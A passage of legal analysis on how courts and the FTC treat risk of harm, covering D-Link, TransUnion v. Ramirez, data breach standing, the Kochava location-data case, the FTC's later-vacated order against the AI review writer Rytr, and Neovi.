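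*Recent FTC Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight Benefits and Risks of Settling vs. Litigating* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, says that only Wyndham had previously obtained a similar provision. It argues that companies that fight the FTC in court may get better terms than those that settle early. Orrick defends companies in such cases, so it has an interest in making this argument, but D-Link's order was clearer about what would count as compliance than most of the FTC's other data security orders that year.

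The court never found D-Link liable. The Cause of Action Institute's *The D-Link Systems Consent Order Explained* says the company agreed only to "continue with" a program it already had, and that the order does not restrict what D-Link may say about the security of its products, which is surprising in the settlement of a deception case. Because D-Link had advertised its security, the FTC was able to obtain the kind of precautions it might have sought in an unfairness case without having to show that anyone was likely to be hurt. If a rival had sold routers with the same flaws but made no promises about security, the FTC would have had only an unfairness claim like the one Donato dismissed.

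## TransUnion v. Ramirez: risk of harm in private lawsuits

A D-Link customer who wanted to sue over the flaws in the company's routers would have faced a different obstacle from the one the FTC faced. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies," which the Supreme Court interprets to mean that a private plaintiff must have standing. To have standing, the plaintiff must show a real injury that was caused by the defendant's conduct and that a court could remedy. Congress cannot waive these requirements, so some people wronged by a company's violation of federal law may be unable to sue in federal court.

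*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) is the leading case on whether a risk counts as an injury. The Supreme Court accepted that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction but not, by itself, an award of damages.

### Clapper and Spokeo

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations challenged a law that let the US government monitor foreigners abroad. They feared the surveillance would pick up their calls and emails with people in other countries. An appeals court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that this would happen. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending."

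The plaintiffs' fear would come true only if the government targeted their contacts, used this particular law to do it, got a special court's approval, intercepted the contacts' messages, and caught the plaintiffs' own messages among them. Even if each of these five steps had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33%. Alito did not calculate the odds, but he was reluctant to guess what independent decision makers would do.

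The plaintiffs had also taken costly precautions, such as traveling to talk in person. Alito held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending, since anyone could then get into court "for the price of a plane ticket." This holding later became a problem for data breach victims who had paid for credit monitoring.

In a footnote, Alito acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which might reasonably lead people to spend money to avoid it. He did not say how large such a risk must be. *Standing Uncertainty*, a law review note by Sand, argues that judges should read the footnote as an expected-value test, in which the size of the harm counts along with its probability. That would bring standing close to the "significant risk" reading of Section 5(n). The footnote gives this idea some support, because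 whether a precaution is reasonable depends on how bad the harm would be. But Alito never mentioned the size of the harm, and he thought the plaintiffs' chain of guesses would fail the "substantial risk" test too.

*Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website that compiles profiles of people. Thomas Robins complained that his profile wrongly described him as an affluent married man with children, a job and a graduate degree. He was out of work and said the errors hurt his chances of finding a job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate. It also lets people claim $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a loss.

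Alito wrote that a violation of the Act was not enough, because an injury must be "concrete," meaning real rather than abstract. A wrong zip code, for example, would be unlikely to hurt anyone. But he added that a "risk of real harm" could be concrete, and sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the risk was large enough. Robins was asking for damages, so lower courts could reasonably conclude that a risk might support them.

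### 8,185 people and a terrorist list

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, sold businesses a product that checked whether a customer was on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the salesman refused to sell it to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list." His wife had to buy the car in her own name.

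Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had an alert in their credit files and had received a similar mailing from TransUnion in the first seven months of 2011. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

The two sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on only 1,853 of these people during those months. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a five-justice majority, had no trouble finding that those 1,853 people had suffered a concrete injury. Telling a business that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation, a harm that American courts have long recognized.

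The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but there was no proof that TransUnion had shown it to a business. Kavanaugh compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. These people could not recover damages for the inaccurate alerts. At the appeals court's rate of about $4,900 each, the award for the remaining 1,853 would be roughly $9 million.

The 6,332 class members argued that they had at least faced a risk of harm, because TransUnion might have sent their reports at any time. Kavanaugh thought they had not proved that this was likely enough. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of four dissenters, pointed out that the company had sent alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months. "If 25 percent is insufficient, then, pray tell, what percentage is?" he asked. Kavanaugh gave no figure, and Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative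 that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

The dissenters had the stronger argument here. The lawsuit covered 46 months, and the two sides agreed on the facts for only seven of them. If TransUnion had sent reports at the same rate in the other 39 months, it would have sent at least one on about three-quarters of the 6,332. The true share was probably lower, because some people rarely apply for credit and the class members had all asked for their files during those seven months, perhaps because they were planning a big purchase. But it was probably still large. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but faulted the plaintiffs' lawyers for not tracking down the people and proving it.

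### Why a risk can support an injunction but not damages

More importantly, Kavanaugh wrote that even a well-proven risk would not have been enough for damages. He noted that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had sought an injunction, and that a plaintiff needs standing separately for each remedy. An injunction can stop a harm before it happens, so it makes sense to grant one when the harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial." Damages compensate people for harm they have already suffered.

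His example was a woman driving home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver swerving across lanes. If he hits her car, she can sue him for the damage. If she gets home safely, she has nothing to be compensated for, although she was in real danger. On this view, people exposed to a risk can wait to see whether it injures them, and sue if it does.

Thomas made the fair objection that this contradicted *Spokeo*, in which the Court had told a lower court to consider the degree of risk in a lawsuit for damages. Kavanaugh answered that *Spokeo* had never held that a mere risk was enough.

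The example also has a practical weakness. A driver knows when another car has hit her and who was driving it, but as the FTC's staff argued in LabMD, victims of identity theft often cannot tell which breach led to it. Someone who has to wait for the injury to sue may then be unable to prove who caused it.

Kavanaugh wrote that a risk might still support damages if it causes a separate harm, such as distress, though he took no position on whether distress would be enough. The 6,332 class members could not use this argument because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

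Plaintiffs whom the ruling keeps out of federal court may still be able to sue in state court. Thomas noted that Article III does not bind state courts, even when they apply federal law, and suggested that TransUnion's victory might therefore end up hurting the company.

### How appeals courts treat stolen data

Well before *TransUnion*, appeals courts disagreed about whether data breach victims could sue over an increased risk of identity theft. PubKGroup's *Considering Standing Law and Future Risk of Harm in Data Breach Litigation*, a legal news article, counted five courts that had found the risk insufficient and four that had held it could be enough. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, one of the four, let customers of the health insurer CareFirst sue over a breach, reasoning that hackers who steal sensitive data probably mean to misuse it. The Supreme Court declined CareFirst's request to review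 the decision, as Cybersecurity Law & Strategy's *Supreme Court Asked Again to Weigh In on Data Breach Standing* (2018) reported.

Since *TransUnion*, some courts have continued to accept the risk of identity theft as a basis for lawsuits. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a criminal gang had stolen a former employee's Social Security number and bank details and posted them on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. The Third Circuit relied on a possibility that Kavanaugh had left open. It held that a substantial risk of identity theft can support a suit for damages if the risk has already caused another harm, such as distress or spending on protection.

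The Fourth Circuit was stricter in *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025). Hackers had obtained the driver's license numbers of nearly 3 million people from an insurer. According to the plaintiffs, the hackers typed publicly available details into the insurer's online quote form, which filled in the license numbers automatically. Four people sued, two of whom had found their numbers on the dark web.

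Judge Julius Richardson held that those two could seek damages, because posting a license number on the dark web resembles the public disclosure of private information, a harm courts have traditionally recognized. The other two knew only that hackers had their numbers. The judges found that this was not a concrete injury, according to *License to Sue*, a commentary by the law firm Ellis & Winters.

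All the plaintiffs' claims based on risk failed. The judges required a substantial risk that the harm would happen "in the near future," and the threat of a second breach did not meet that standard. Even the two plaintiffs who could seek damages therefore had no basis for an injunction to improve the company's security. *Data breach class actions* (2025), by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, quotes the panel as saying that a plaintiff may have standing for damages but not for an injunction. These two plaintiffs' situation was the reverse of the one Kavanaugh described, because the disclosure had already happened and a repeat was not imminent.

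The distinction between the two pairs of plaintiffs makes sense if the injury is a loss of privacy, but less sense as a measure of danger, because a thief who never shares a stolen number can still use it for fraud.

The two sides settled, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the petition for review, leaving the ruling in place, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026).

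Other rulings from 2026 have also gone against plaintiffs. In April, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a lawsuit over a breach at Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency ATMs. Maatman, Bjork and Garippo (2026) explain in *Georgia Federal Court Holds That to Establish Article III Standing to Sue* that the plaintiff had claimed a significant risk of identity theft but had not described any specific misuse of his data.

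Even actual fraud may not be enough to establish standing. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) describes a plaintiff who blamed a data breach for a fraudulent cellphone account. The First Circuit ruled against her partly because she had not shown that the stolen information was the kind a criminal would need to open such an account. Her case illustrates that people who wait to sue until they are hurt may still be unable to trace the harm to the breach.

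### Are risk and anxiety real harms?

The privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argued in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) that courts take too narrow a view of how a data breach harms people. They argued that a person whose Social Security number has been stolen is worse off immediately. The person has to watch for fraud, perhaps for years, and may put off looking for a house or a job for fear that a thief has ruined their credit.

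Solove and Citron pointed out that the law already compensates people for similar harms. Some courts award damages to patients whose doctors' mistakes reduced their chance of recovery, and some make polluters pay for medical tests for people exposed to toxic chemicals. Privacy law has long allowed damages for distress alone. In their view, judges who call the harm from a data breach too speculative are holding it to a stricter standard than other harms that are just as uncertain.

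The main objection to paying people for risk is that most of the money goes to those who will never be hurt. Suppose a breach affects 3 million people, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 to fraud. Paying each person $10 for that risk would cost the company $30 million. That equals the total expected loss, but about 2,970,000 people would be paid for a fraud that never happens, and the 30,000 or so victims would each get only $10 toward a $1,000 loss.

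Anxiety raises a similar problem, because it is easy to claim and hard to check. Businesses have long complained about paying such claims. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to a "barrage of no-injury class actions" in which lawyers sought damages for everyone affected by a violation, whether or not it had hurt them.

Solove and Citron's best reply is that the company may otherwise pay nothing for a loss of $30 million, because the 30,000 victims may be unable to prove which breach led to the fraud. The company would then have less reason to improve its security. This is a strong argument for making companies pay for the risks they create, but a weaker one for paying the money to people who have lost nothing, since a fine would give companies the same incentive.

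Plaintiffs who establish standing may still gain little from it. *Legal and Economic Analysis of “Risk of Future Economic Harm” Theories*, an article from the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics, describes a case in which a court found standing because of a substantial risk of identity theft. The court still refused to award the cost of credit monitoring, because the risk was not the "appreciable harm" that a negligence claim required.

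### Why the FTC is in a different position

These limits on private lawsuits do not bind the FTC in its own tribunal, because Article III limits only the federal courts. In *LabMD*, the Commissioners rejected the comparison with private lawsuits. When the agency sues in federal court, it acts for the public and, unlike a customer, does not have to show that it was injured itself. Justice Thomas wrote in a separate opinion in *Spokeo* that, traditionally, the government was generally responsible for acting against wrongs to the whole community, and private citizens could do so only if they had suffered some special damage of their own.

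The majority in *TransUnion* relied on the same division of labor. Kavanaugh wrote that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue companies that break the law, and that private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people." His argument for keeping uninjured plaintiffs out of court therefore also supports letting a public agency act.

Section 5(n) limits the FTC, but Congress could amend it to let the agency act against any practice that "might" injure consumers. Congress could not give uninjured consumers the right to sue for damages in federal court.

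Judges may still borrow from standing cases when they interpret "likely." They have far more rulings on when a risk is too speculative for a private lawsuit than on what "likely" means in Section 5(n). The wording is also similar. The FTC's 1980 footnote refers to a "significant risk of concrete harm," and the Supreme Court to a "substantial risk" and a "concrete" injury. In Wyndham, Judge Salas took a private data breach case seriously enough to explain why the FTC's allegations were different.

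Some of the borrowed reasoning would weaken the FTC's position. The agency's data security cases often depend on predicting what unknown hackers will do, and Alito distrusted predictions about independent actors. Kavanaugh's example of the reckless driver also weakens the FTC staff's argument in LabMD that creating a significant risk is itself a substantial injury.

But judges would have no good reason to borrow the phrase "certainly impending." Congress wrote "likely," and "certainly impending" demands more than "likely" does, even if "likely" is read to mean "probable."

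The difference between injunctions and damages would also help the FTC. An FTC order usually governs a company's future conduct, as an injunction does. The order against LabMD required a security program and notices to patients, not payments to them. If a substantial and imminent risk is enough for a private plaintiff who wants an injunction, it is hard to see why a public agency should have to show that someone has already been hurt.

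The comparison would help the FTC less when a danger has already passed, as when LabMD removed LimeWire in 2008, because an injunction can prevent only future harm. It would also help less when the harm may be many years away, because courts that accept a risk as grounds for an injunction require the harm to be imminent.

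## FTC v. Kochava: location data and possible harm

In August 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho company that sold records of where people's phones had been. The FTC said buyers could use the records to find people who had visited abortion clinics, domestic violence shelters or places of worship, and could then harm them. As in D-Link, the FTC named no one the company's product had hurt, and in May 2023 a federal judge dismissed the complaint. Unlike in D-Link, the FTC added new facts and tried again, and in February 2024 the same judge let the case go ahead. He applied the same legal test both times, so the new facts explain the different rulings.

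### What Kochava sold

Kochava is a data broker. It collects and sells information about people, most of whom have never heard of it. It bought location records from other brokers. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Kochava advertised a feed that covered about 35 million phones a day and recorded each one more than 90 times on average, or about every 15 minutes. The data could often locate a phone to within 10 meters.

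Each record included the phone's mobile advertising ID, a string of letters and numbers that lets advertisers recognize a device. The ID is not a name, but a buyer could often work out whose phone it was. The buyer could find the IDs recorded at a clinic and trace one to the place where the phone was kept overnight, which is probably the owner's home. The FTC pointed out that property records could then reveal who lives there.

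In a free sample of Kochava's data, FTC staff found a phone that had visited a women's reproductive health clinic and traced it to a single-family house. Another phone appeared to have spent the night at a shelter for at-risk pregnant women and new mothers.

The sample was available on Amazon's online data marketplace until about June 2022, and one day of it covered more than 61 million phones. The FTC alleged that people could request it from a personal email address, give their company as "self" and describe their purpose as "business." Kochava had approved such requests in as little as 24 hours without asking anything else.

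EPIC's *FTC Sues Data Broker Kochava for Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2022), a statement from a privacy group, quotes the FTC's list of harms that might follow: "stigma, stalking, discrimination, job loss, and even physical violence." For any of these to happen, someone other than Kochava would have to get the data, identify a person and decide to harm them.

### The 2023 dismissal

In his May 2023 *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho accepted most of the FTC's legal argument. He quoted *Neovi*, the Ninth Circuit's decision about an online check service, and held that a company can "cause" substantial injury merely by creating "a significant risk of concrete harm," even if someone else would do the final damage. The FTC had identified victims in *Neovi* but not in *Kochava*, so Winmill was applying the phrase to a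 harder case.

Winmill's reading resembles the FTC staff's argument in LabMD that creating a significant risk is itself a substantial injury. But he also wrote that the FTC had to allege that Kochava's practices were "likely" to lead to injury. He seems to have treated "significant risk" and "likely" as the same requirement. He did not say whether a very grave harm could meet it even if the harm was improbable.

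The FTC lost on the facts it alleged. Winmill wrote that the agency had "not attached any degree of probability" to the risks and had said only that harm "could" occur. In a footnote he listed 19 phrases from the complaint, such as "may be used" and "it is possible." He also cited the D-Link ruling, in which Judge Donato had dismissed an unfairness claim for the same reason.

The FTC had asked Judge Winmill to infer that injury was probable because the information was so sensitive. The agency relied on a Ninth Circuit remark that disclosing facts such as a person's HIV status may lead directly to injury. Winmill replied that the Ninth Circuit had assumed the facts were already tied to a particular person. Kochava's location data was not tied to particular people, and the FTC admitted that buyers would have to take more steps to identify anyone.

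Winmill ruled for the FTC on the rest of the unfairness test. People could not reasonably avoid the harm because they did not know that Kochava had their data. The general benefits of location data did not help Kochava much, because the FTC wanted the company to remove only the records of locations near sensitive places.

Kochava also mentioned a new feature called Privacy Block and argued that the FTC was challenging only past conduct. Winmill rejected this argument because the company could easily go back to its old practices. He dismissed the complaint but gave the FTC a chance to amend it.

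### What the FTC added

The FTC's amended complaint, filed in June 2023, added the allegation that Kochava also sold data identifying phones' owners, so buyers did not have to work out who they were. Kochava's Database Graph product linked advertising IDs to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Kochava advertised that the product covered more than 300 million people in the US, with up to 300 facts about each. One company had contracted for profiles of at least 150 million people every month.

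Kochava also sold lists of phones whose owners had something in common. One list, "Expecting Parents," contained more than 11.4 million devices that Kochava selected because their owners used apps that track pregnancy, ovulation or menstruation.

The FTC then described what other people had done with similar data:

- A group used phone location data to identify a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with gay people. He had to resign.
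- A data broker sent advertisements about abortion and its alternatives to women whose phones had been in or near the waiting rooms of reproductive health clinics. The Massachusetts attorney general took action against it.
- Another group aimed anti-abortion advertisements at women who had visited Planned Parenthood and similar places. People saw them 14.3 million times.

The FTC also argued that Kochava's lack of control over who got its data made such injuries more likely.

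Kochava again asked Winmill to dismiss the case, objecting that none of the FTC's "anecdotes" involved Kochava's data. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), Winmill answered that this "misses the point," because harm from the sale of similar data supports the claim that Kochava's sales are likely to cause injury. He held that the amended complaint "easily" met the standard.

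Kochava also insisted that the new allegations were false because its products were separate and customers could not link them to build a profile of someone. It asked for sanctions over the amended complaint, but Winmill denied the request in a separate *Memorandum Decision and Order*. If Kochava was right about its products, the FTC would have lost one of its best facts at trial. But on a motion to dismiss, Winmill had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true.

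### From possible to likely

The amended complaint, like the first, did not include a percentage. When Winmill asked for a "degree of probability," he evidently wanted facts, not a number, to show that harm was more than theoretical. The FTC supplied two main kinds of facts.

The names made it easier to cause harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to expose someone who visited a clinic, but only 50 of them have the skill and patience to turn an advertising ID into a name. If they can buy the name along with the ID, nearly all 1,000 can expose that person.

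The cases of the priest and the clinic advertisements showed that people do act on such motives. Courts distrust predictions about what strangers will do, as the Supreme Court did in *Clapper*, but a prediction that someone will misuse location data is much less speculative if others have already done so.

But a few incidents don't show how often such harm occurs, and these don't support every harm on the FTC's list. The priest lost his position, and the women received advertisements that many would have found distressing, but none of the examples involved stalking or physical violence. Winmill did not consider each harm separately. At trial, the FTC might have had trouble proving that violence was likely, though it could have won on the other harms alone.

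The lack of a rate of harm matters less because Kochava's data covers so many people. If only one in a million of the 300 million people suffered a serious harm, there would still be 300 victims. Injury to consumers as a group would then be almost certain, so Winmill did not have to choose between the two readings of "likely."

The early stage of the case also helped the FTC. Winmill noted that the plausibility test "does not impose a probability requirement," since a complaint only has to give reason to expect that evidence will be found.

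Donato had applied much the same standard to D-Link, since both judges required more than a mere possibility of injury. The cases differed more in their facts, because the FTC did not use the break-ins at ASUS, a rival router maker, against D-Link as it used the priest's case against Kochava.

### Privacy as an injury in itself

The FTC's second theory was that people are injured as soon as Kochava sells their information, whatever the buyer does with it. The Commissioners had said something similar about LabMD's patient file, but the Eleventh Circuit doubted in 2016 that Section 5(n) covers such intangible harm.

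In 2023, Judge Winmill reasoned that an invasion of privacy could itself be an injury, because "injury" in law means the invasion of a legally protected interest, and American law has long protected privacy. But the injury also has to be "substantial," and he gave three reasons why this one was not. First, buyers of the location data could only infer private facts, and they might be wrong, since someone who goes to a cancer clinic twice in a week may be visiting a relative or repairing equipment. Second, a stranger could lawfully learn much of the same information by watching people on the street or looking up property records. Third, the FTC had not indicated how many people were affected.

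The second reason was the weakest because, although a stranger can watch one person walk into a clinic, nobody can follow 35 million people in person and record their locations every 15 minutes. The Supreme Court had recognized this kind of difference in *Carpenter*, a 2018 case about police access to phone records, writing that location history offers "an intimate window into a person's life."

Winmill relied on *Carpenter* when he accepted the privacy theory in 2024. He wrote that Kochava was not selling "bits and pieces" of data that people could lawfully get elsewhere. The FTC also answered his other two objections in its amended complaint. It put the number of people at more than 300 million and alleged that Kochava drew its own conclusions about them from better evidence than location alone. Winmill wrote that using an app every day to manage cancer treatment "leaves little to the imagination."

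The allegation about names therefore helped both theories. In 2023 Winmill wrote that people suffer no privacy injury if a buyer uses their location only for statistics and never connects it to them. On that view, even the privacy theory required predicting what buyers would do. The FTC no longer had to make that prediction once it alleged that Kochava sold names with the data.

Kochava kept fighting this theory. It cited an article by Douglas Meal, a law professor, who pointed to a sentence in the 1993 Senate report on Section 5(n) saying that emotional and "more subjective types of harm alone" should not be enough. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill replied that an intangible injury need not be subjective. This distinction is fair, because whether a company has sold someone's medical history does not depend on how that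 person feels about it.

### The settlement

Kochava moved its data business to a subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, and the FTC added that company to the case. In 2025, Winmill denied a third motion to dismiss and confirmed that the FTC did not have to allege that Kochava had already caused harm.

Kochava had argued that *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended Chevron deference, required Winmill to reconsider. He said it made no difference, because he had never deferred to the FTC's interpretation. The FTC can therefore cite his rulings as an example of a judge accepting "significant risk" without deference. But he took the phrase from *Neovi* and did not examine the word "likely" as closely as Chappell, the FTC's administrative law judge, had in LabMD. As a district judge, he also could not bind other courts.

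Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026) reported on February 27 that Kochava and the FTC had reached a deal. The Commissioners approved it 2-0 in May, according to the FTC, and Winmill signed it on June 25.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the companies neither admit nor deny the allegations. For 10 years, they may not sell or share location data from medical facilities, religious organizations, schools, shelters and certain other places. The only exception is when they deal directly with a consumer who has expressly agreed and asked for a service that uses the data. They must also check that people consented to the collection of any other location data they buy, and stop using any data without confirmed consent.

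*FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, a Notice & Comment blog post by three authors, including two former FTC officials, calls the outcome a victory. The post correctly says the court required only a likelihood of harm. But it also says the court found that Kochava's sales constitute substantial injury, when Winmill had decided only that the FTC's claim was plausible. Because the case settled, no court ever ruled on whether the sales were likely to hurt anyone.

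The post also criticizes the order for leaving out places, such as union offices and prisons, that a 2024 order against another broker, X-Mode, had covered. Its more important objection is that a stalker can learn a person's routine from a week of visits to a coffee shop, without knowing about a visit to a shelter. The order still lets the companies sell that kind of data if they can confirm that the person consented.

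## Rytr: an AI writing tool and harm by its users

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of unfairness and deception because one of its features wrote consumer reviews that customers could post as their own. The case was the first in which the agency applied the injury test in Section 5(n) to a generative AI product. Rytr settled, but the FTC, under new leadership, set the settlement aside in December 2025 and said the company had not broken the law.

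As in Kochava, any harm depended on what customers did with the product. The FTC did not allege that any customer had posted a review.

### The complaint and the settlement

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr offered 43 kinds of writing, from emails to story plots, and charged $29 a month for unlimited text. In April 2021 it added a "Testimonial & Review" option. Users picked a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried," typed in a few keywords and received up to three reviews.

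Rytr's tool made up details that users had not entered. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," it generated a review in the voice of a "thrilled" dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. For an unnamed roofing company, it generated a review in the voice of a roofer who had been a client for over two years. The FTC alleged that such reviews would "almost certainly be false" if users posted them, because the details had nothing to do with what the users had typed.

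The FTC counted 630 subscribers who had each generated more than 100 reviews, including 114 with more than 1,000 and 24 with more than 10,000. In December 2022, one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of about one every 68 seconds. Another generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

The FTC argued that fake reviews would lead shoppers to waste money on disappointing products and take sales away from honest businesses. Shoppers could not protect themselves because the reviews looked real. Consumer Reports (2024), which supported the case, cited a survey in which almost half of the people who read reviews always or nearly always checked them before buying something new.

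The complaint against Rytr had two counts, one for unfairness and one for supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under the latter theory, a company violates Section 5 by giving others the means to mislead the public.

The Commissioners approved the complaint three to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on December 16, 2024, banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr had already dropped its review feature. It paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

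### The two dissents

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak argued in her dissent that the unfairness count failed the first part of the test (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). She objected that the complaint treated drafts as finished reviews by assuming that users would post them without correcting them. She found this implausible because Rytr gave users up to three versions to compare. If injury had been likely, she wrote, the FTC could presumably have found at least one false review that had reached consumers.

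"Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," Holyoak wrote. She probably meant that the FTC needs facts to back up its predictions, since in the same paragraph she asked whether there was a "likelihood" of injury. Judges Donato and Winmill had asked for the same thing in D-Link and Kochava. Taken literally, her sentence would delete the words "is likely to cause" from Section 5(n), which allow the FTC to act on proof that harm is likely.

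She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. It could help people post honest reviews they would not otherwise write. Even an invented detail could be useful, because a dog owner who read the line about shedding might remember that their own dog was shedding more and change the draft to say so.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson argued against the other count in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He wrote that the majority's theory would also apply to the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards, since someone could use any of these to deceive. He accepted that a company may be liable if its product has no reasonable use except deception, and wrote that he "might agree" with the complaint if that were true of Rytr's tool. He also accepted that a company may be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product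 to break the law. He cited a 1963 case about a clockmaker that had licensed its famous trademark to a company it knew was misleading buyers.

Ferguson added that it was too early for the FTC to regulate AI aggressively. He wrote that "doomsayers" warned AI might even threaten human civilization, but that neither they nor AI's supporters really understood its potential. He called this ignorance "a reason to stay our hand." Ignorance about AI's potential is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is not evidence that harm is unlikely.

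### The FTC sets the order aside

By late 2025, Ferguson was the FTC's chairman, and he and Mark Meador were its only Commissioners. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, the agency was to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation." Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* reports that the Rytr decision of December 22 was the first FTC action to carry out the plan. The vote was 2-0, according to the FTC, and because Rytr consented, no one argued for keeping the order.

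The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the complaint did not contain enough facts to show that Rytr's platform was likely to cause "any injury to consumers, much less substantial injury." It does not define "likely," and it cites neither the 1980 footnote about "significant risk" nor the LabMD decision, so it does not adopt either of the two readings.

They also faulted the complaint for asserting, "[w]ithout any empirical or even qualitative evidence," that the tool had almost no legitimate use. They thought the complaint contradicted itself by saying that the tool wrote detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. This reply is weak because the majority objected to the software making up the details. Speed helps a customer who has an honest opinion to share, but shoppers gain nothing from made-up details.

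The third ground was the burden the order placed on AI innovation. The Commissioners reasoned that because Rytr had broken no law, the order protected nobody, so any burden was undue. They did not try to measure the burden. Their argument depends on the finding of no violation, and they did not say that an AI company may continue an unfair practice because stopping it would slow innovation.

Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), a law firm's client alert, reads the decision as ruling out theories that rely mainly on "speculative downstream misuse." That fairly describes what the current Commissioners will accept. But no court reviewed the settlement or its reversal, and a later Commission could change course again.

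### The case for the original complaint

The 2024 majority had already answered the comparison with pencils. In reply to critics including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the FTC (2024) wrote that the case was "narrowly focused on the facts" and that a company would not break the law simply by offering to generate reviews. The case rested on the tool's ability to produce unlimited, realistic reviews from almost no input, and on the fact that some subscribers had used it to produce thousands. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr had records of what its customers wrote, which showed that one had generated 83,000 reviews of moving services.

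Holyoak partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used." The dispute was mostly about whether anyone had used them. The 24 heaviest users each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and it's hard to believe that none of them posted any, though a few subscribers may have been testing the software. The Commissioners did not mention these numbers when they rejected the unfairness count in 2025, but they should have, because the numbers are evidence that customers were misusing the tool.

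It is much harder to tell whether the injury was substantial, because nothing in the complaint indicates how many reviews were posted or how many shoppers they misled. The 24 heaviest users generated at least 340,000 reviews. If they posted half, and each posted review led one shopper to waste $50, shoppers lost about $8.5 million. If they posted only 1%, and one in ten of those reviews led a shopper to waste $50, the loss was about $17,000.

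The FTC could have done more to fill this gap. It had the text of some of the reviews and could have searched for them online. It could also have described the harm that fake reviews had caused elsewhere, as its amended complaint against Kochava did for location data. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that defended the case, quoted a former Commissioner as saying that fake reviews reward "bad actors" and harm honest companies. That is very plausible, but it doesn't show how much harm Rytr's customers did. The dissenters were right that the complaint fell short, though a better one might have succeeded.

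### Neovi: a service whose users had committed fraud

In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld an unfairness ruling against Neovi for its users' fraud. From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex.com, which let people create checks and send them by post or email. Users entered a bank account number, and the site produced a check that was valid without a signature. For years Neovi did not verify that the account belonged to the user.

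Fraudsters took advantage of this. Over six years, Neovi froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Their owners had created nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all checks drawn through the site. Victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself.

In 2005, Neovi began testing bank accounts by depositing between three and twenty cents and asking the user to report the amount. But it tested only one account per user and did not apply the test to emailed checks.

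Neovi argued that its users had created the checks. Judge Margaret McKeown replied that by this logic a publisher doesn't create books, because it needs authors to write them. She wrote that a company can be responsible for helping other people's fraud if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of its actions, even without actual knowledge of the harm. Neovi had in any case received thousands of complaints, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the start.

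McKeown also stressed that Neovi was liable for "its own deeds" in creating and delivering unverified checks, not for aiding someone else's crime. Rytr likewise wrote the reviews but left users to edit and post them, while Neovi delivered finished checks.

The bigger difference is the evidence of harm. The FTC could show that Neovi's customers had committed fraud on a huge scale and that the company knew about the problem. Against Rytr, it had records of suspicious use but could point to no posted review, misled shopper or complaint to the company.

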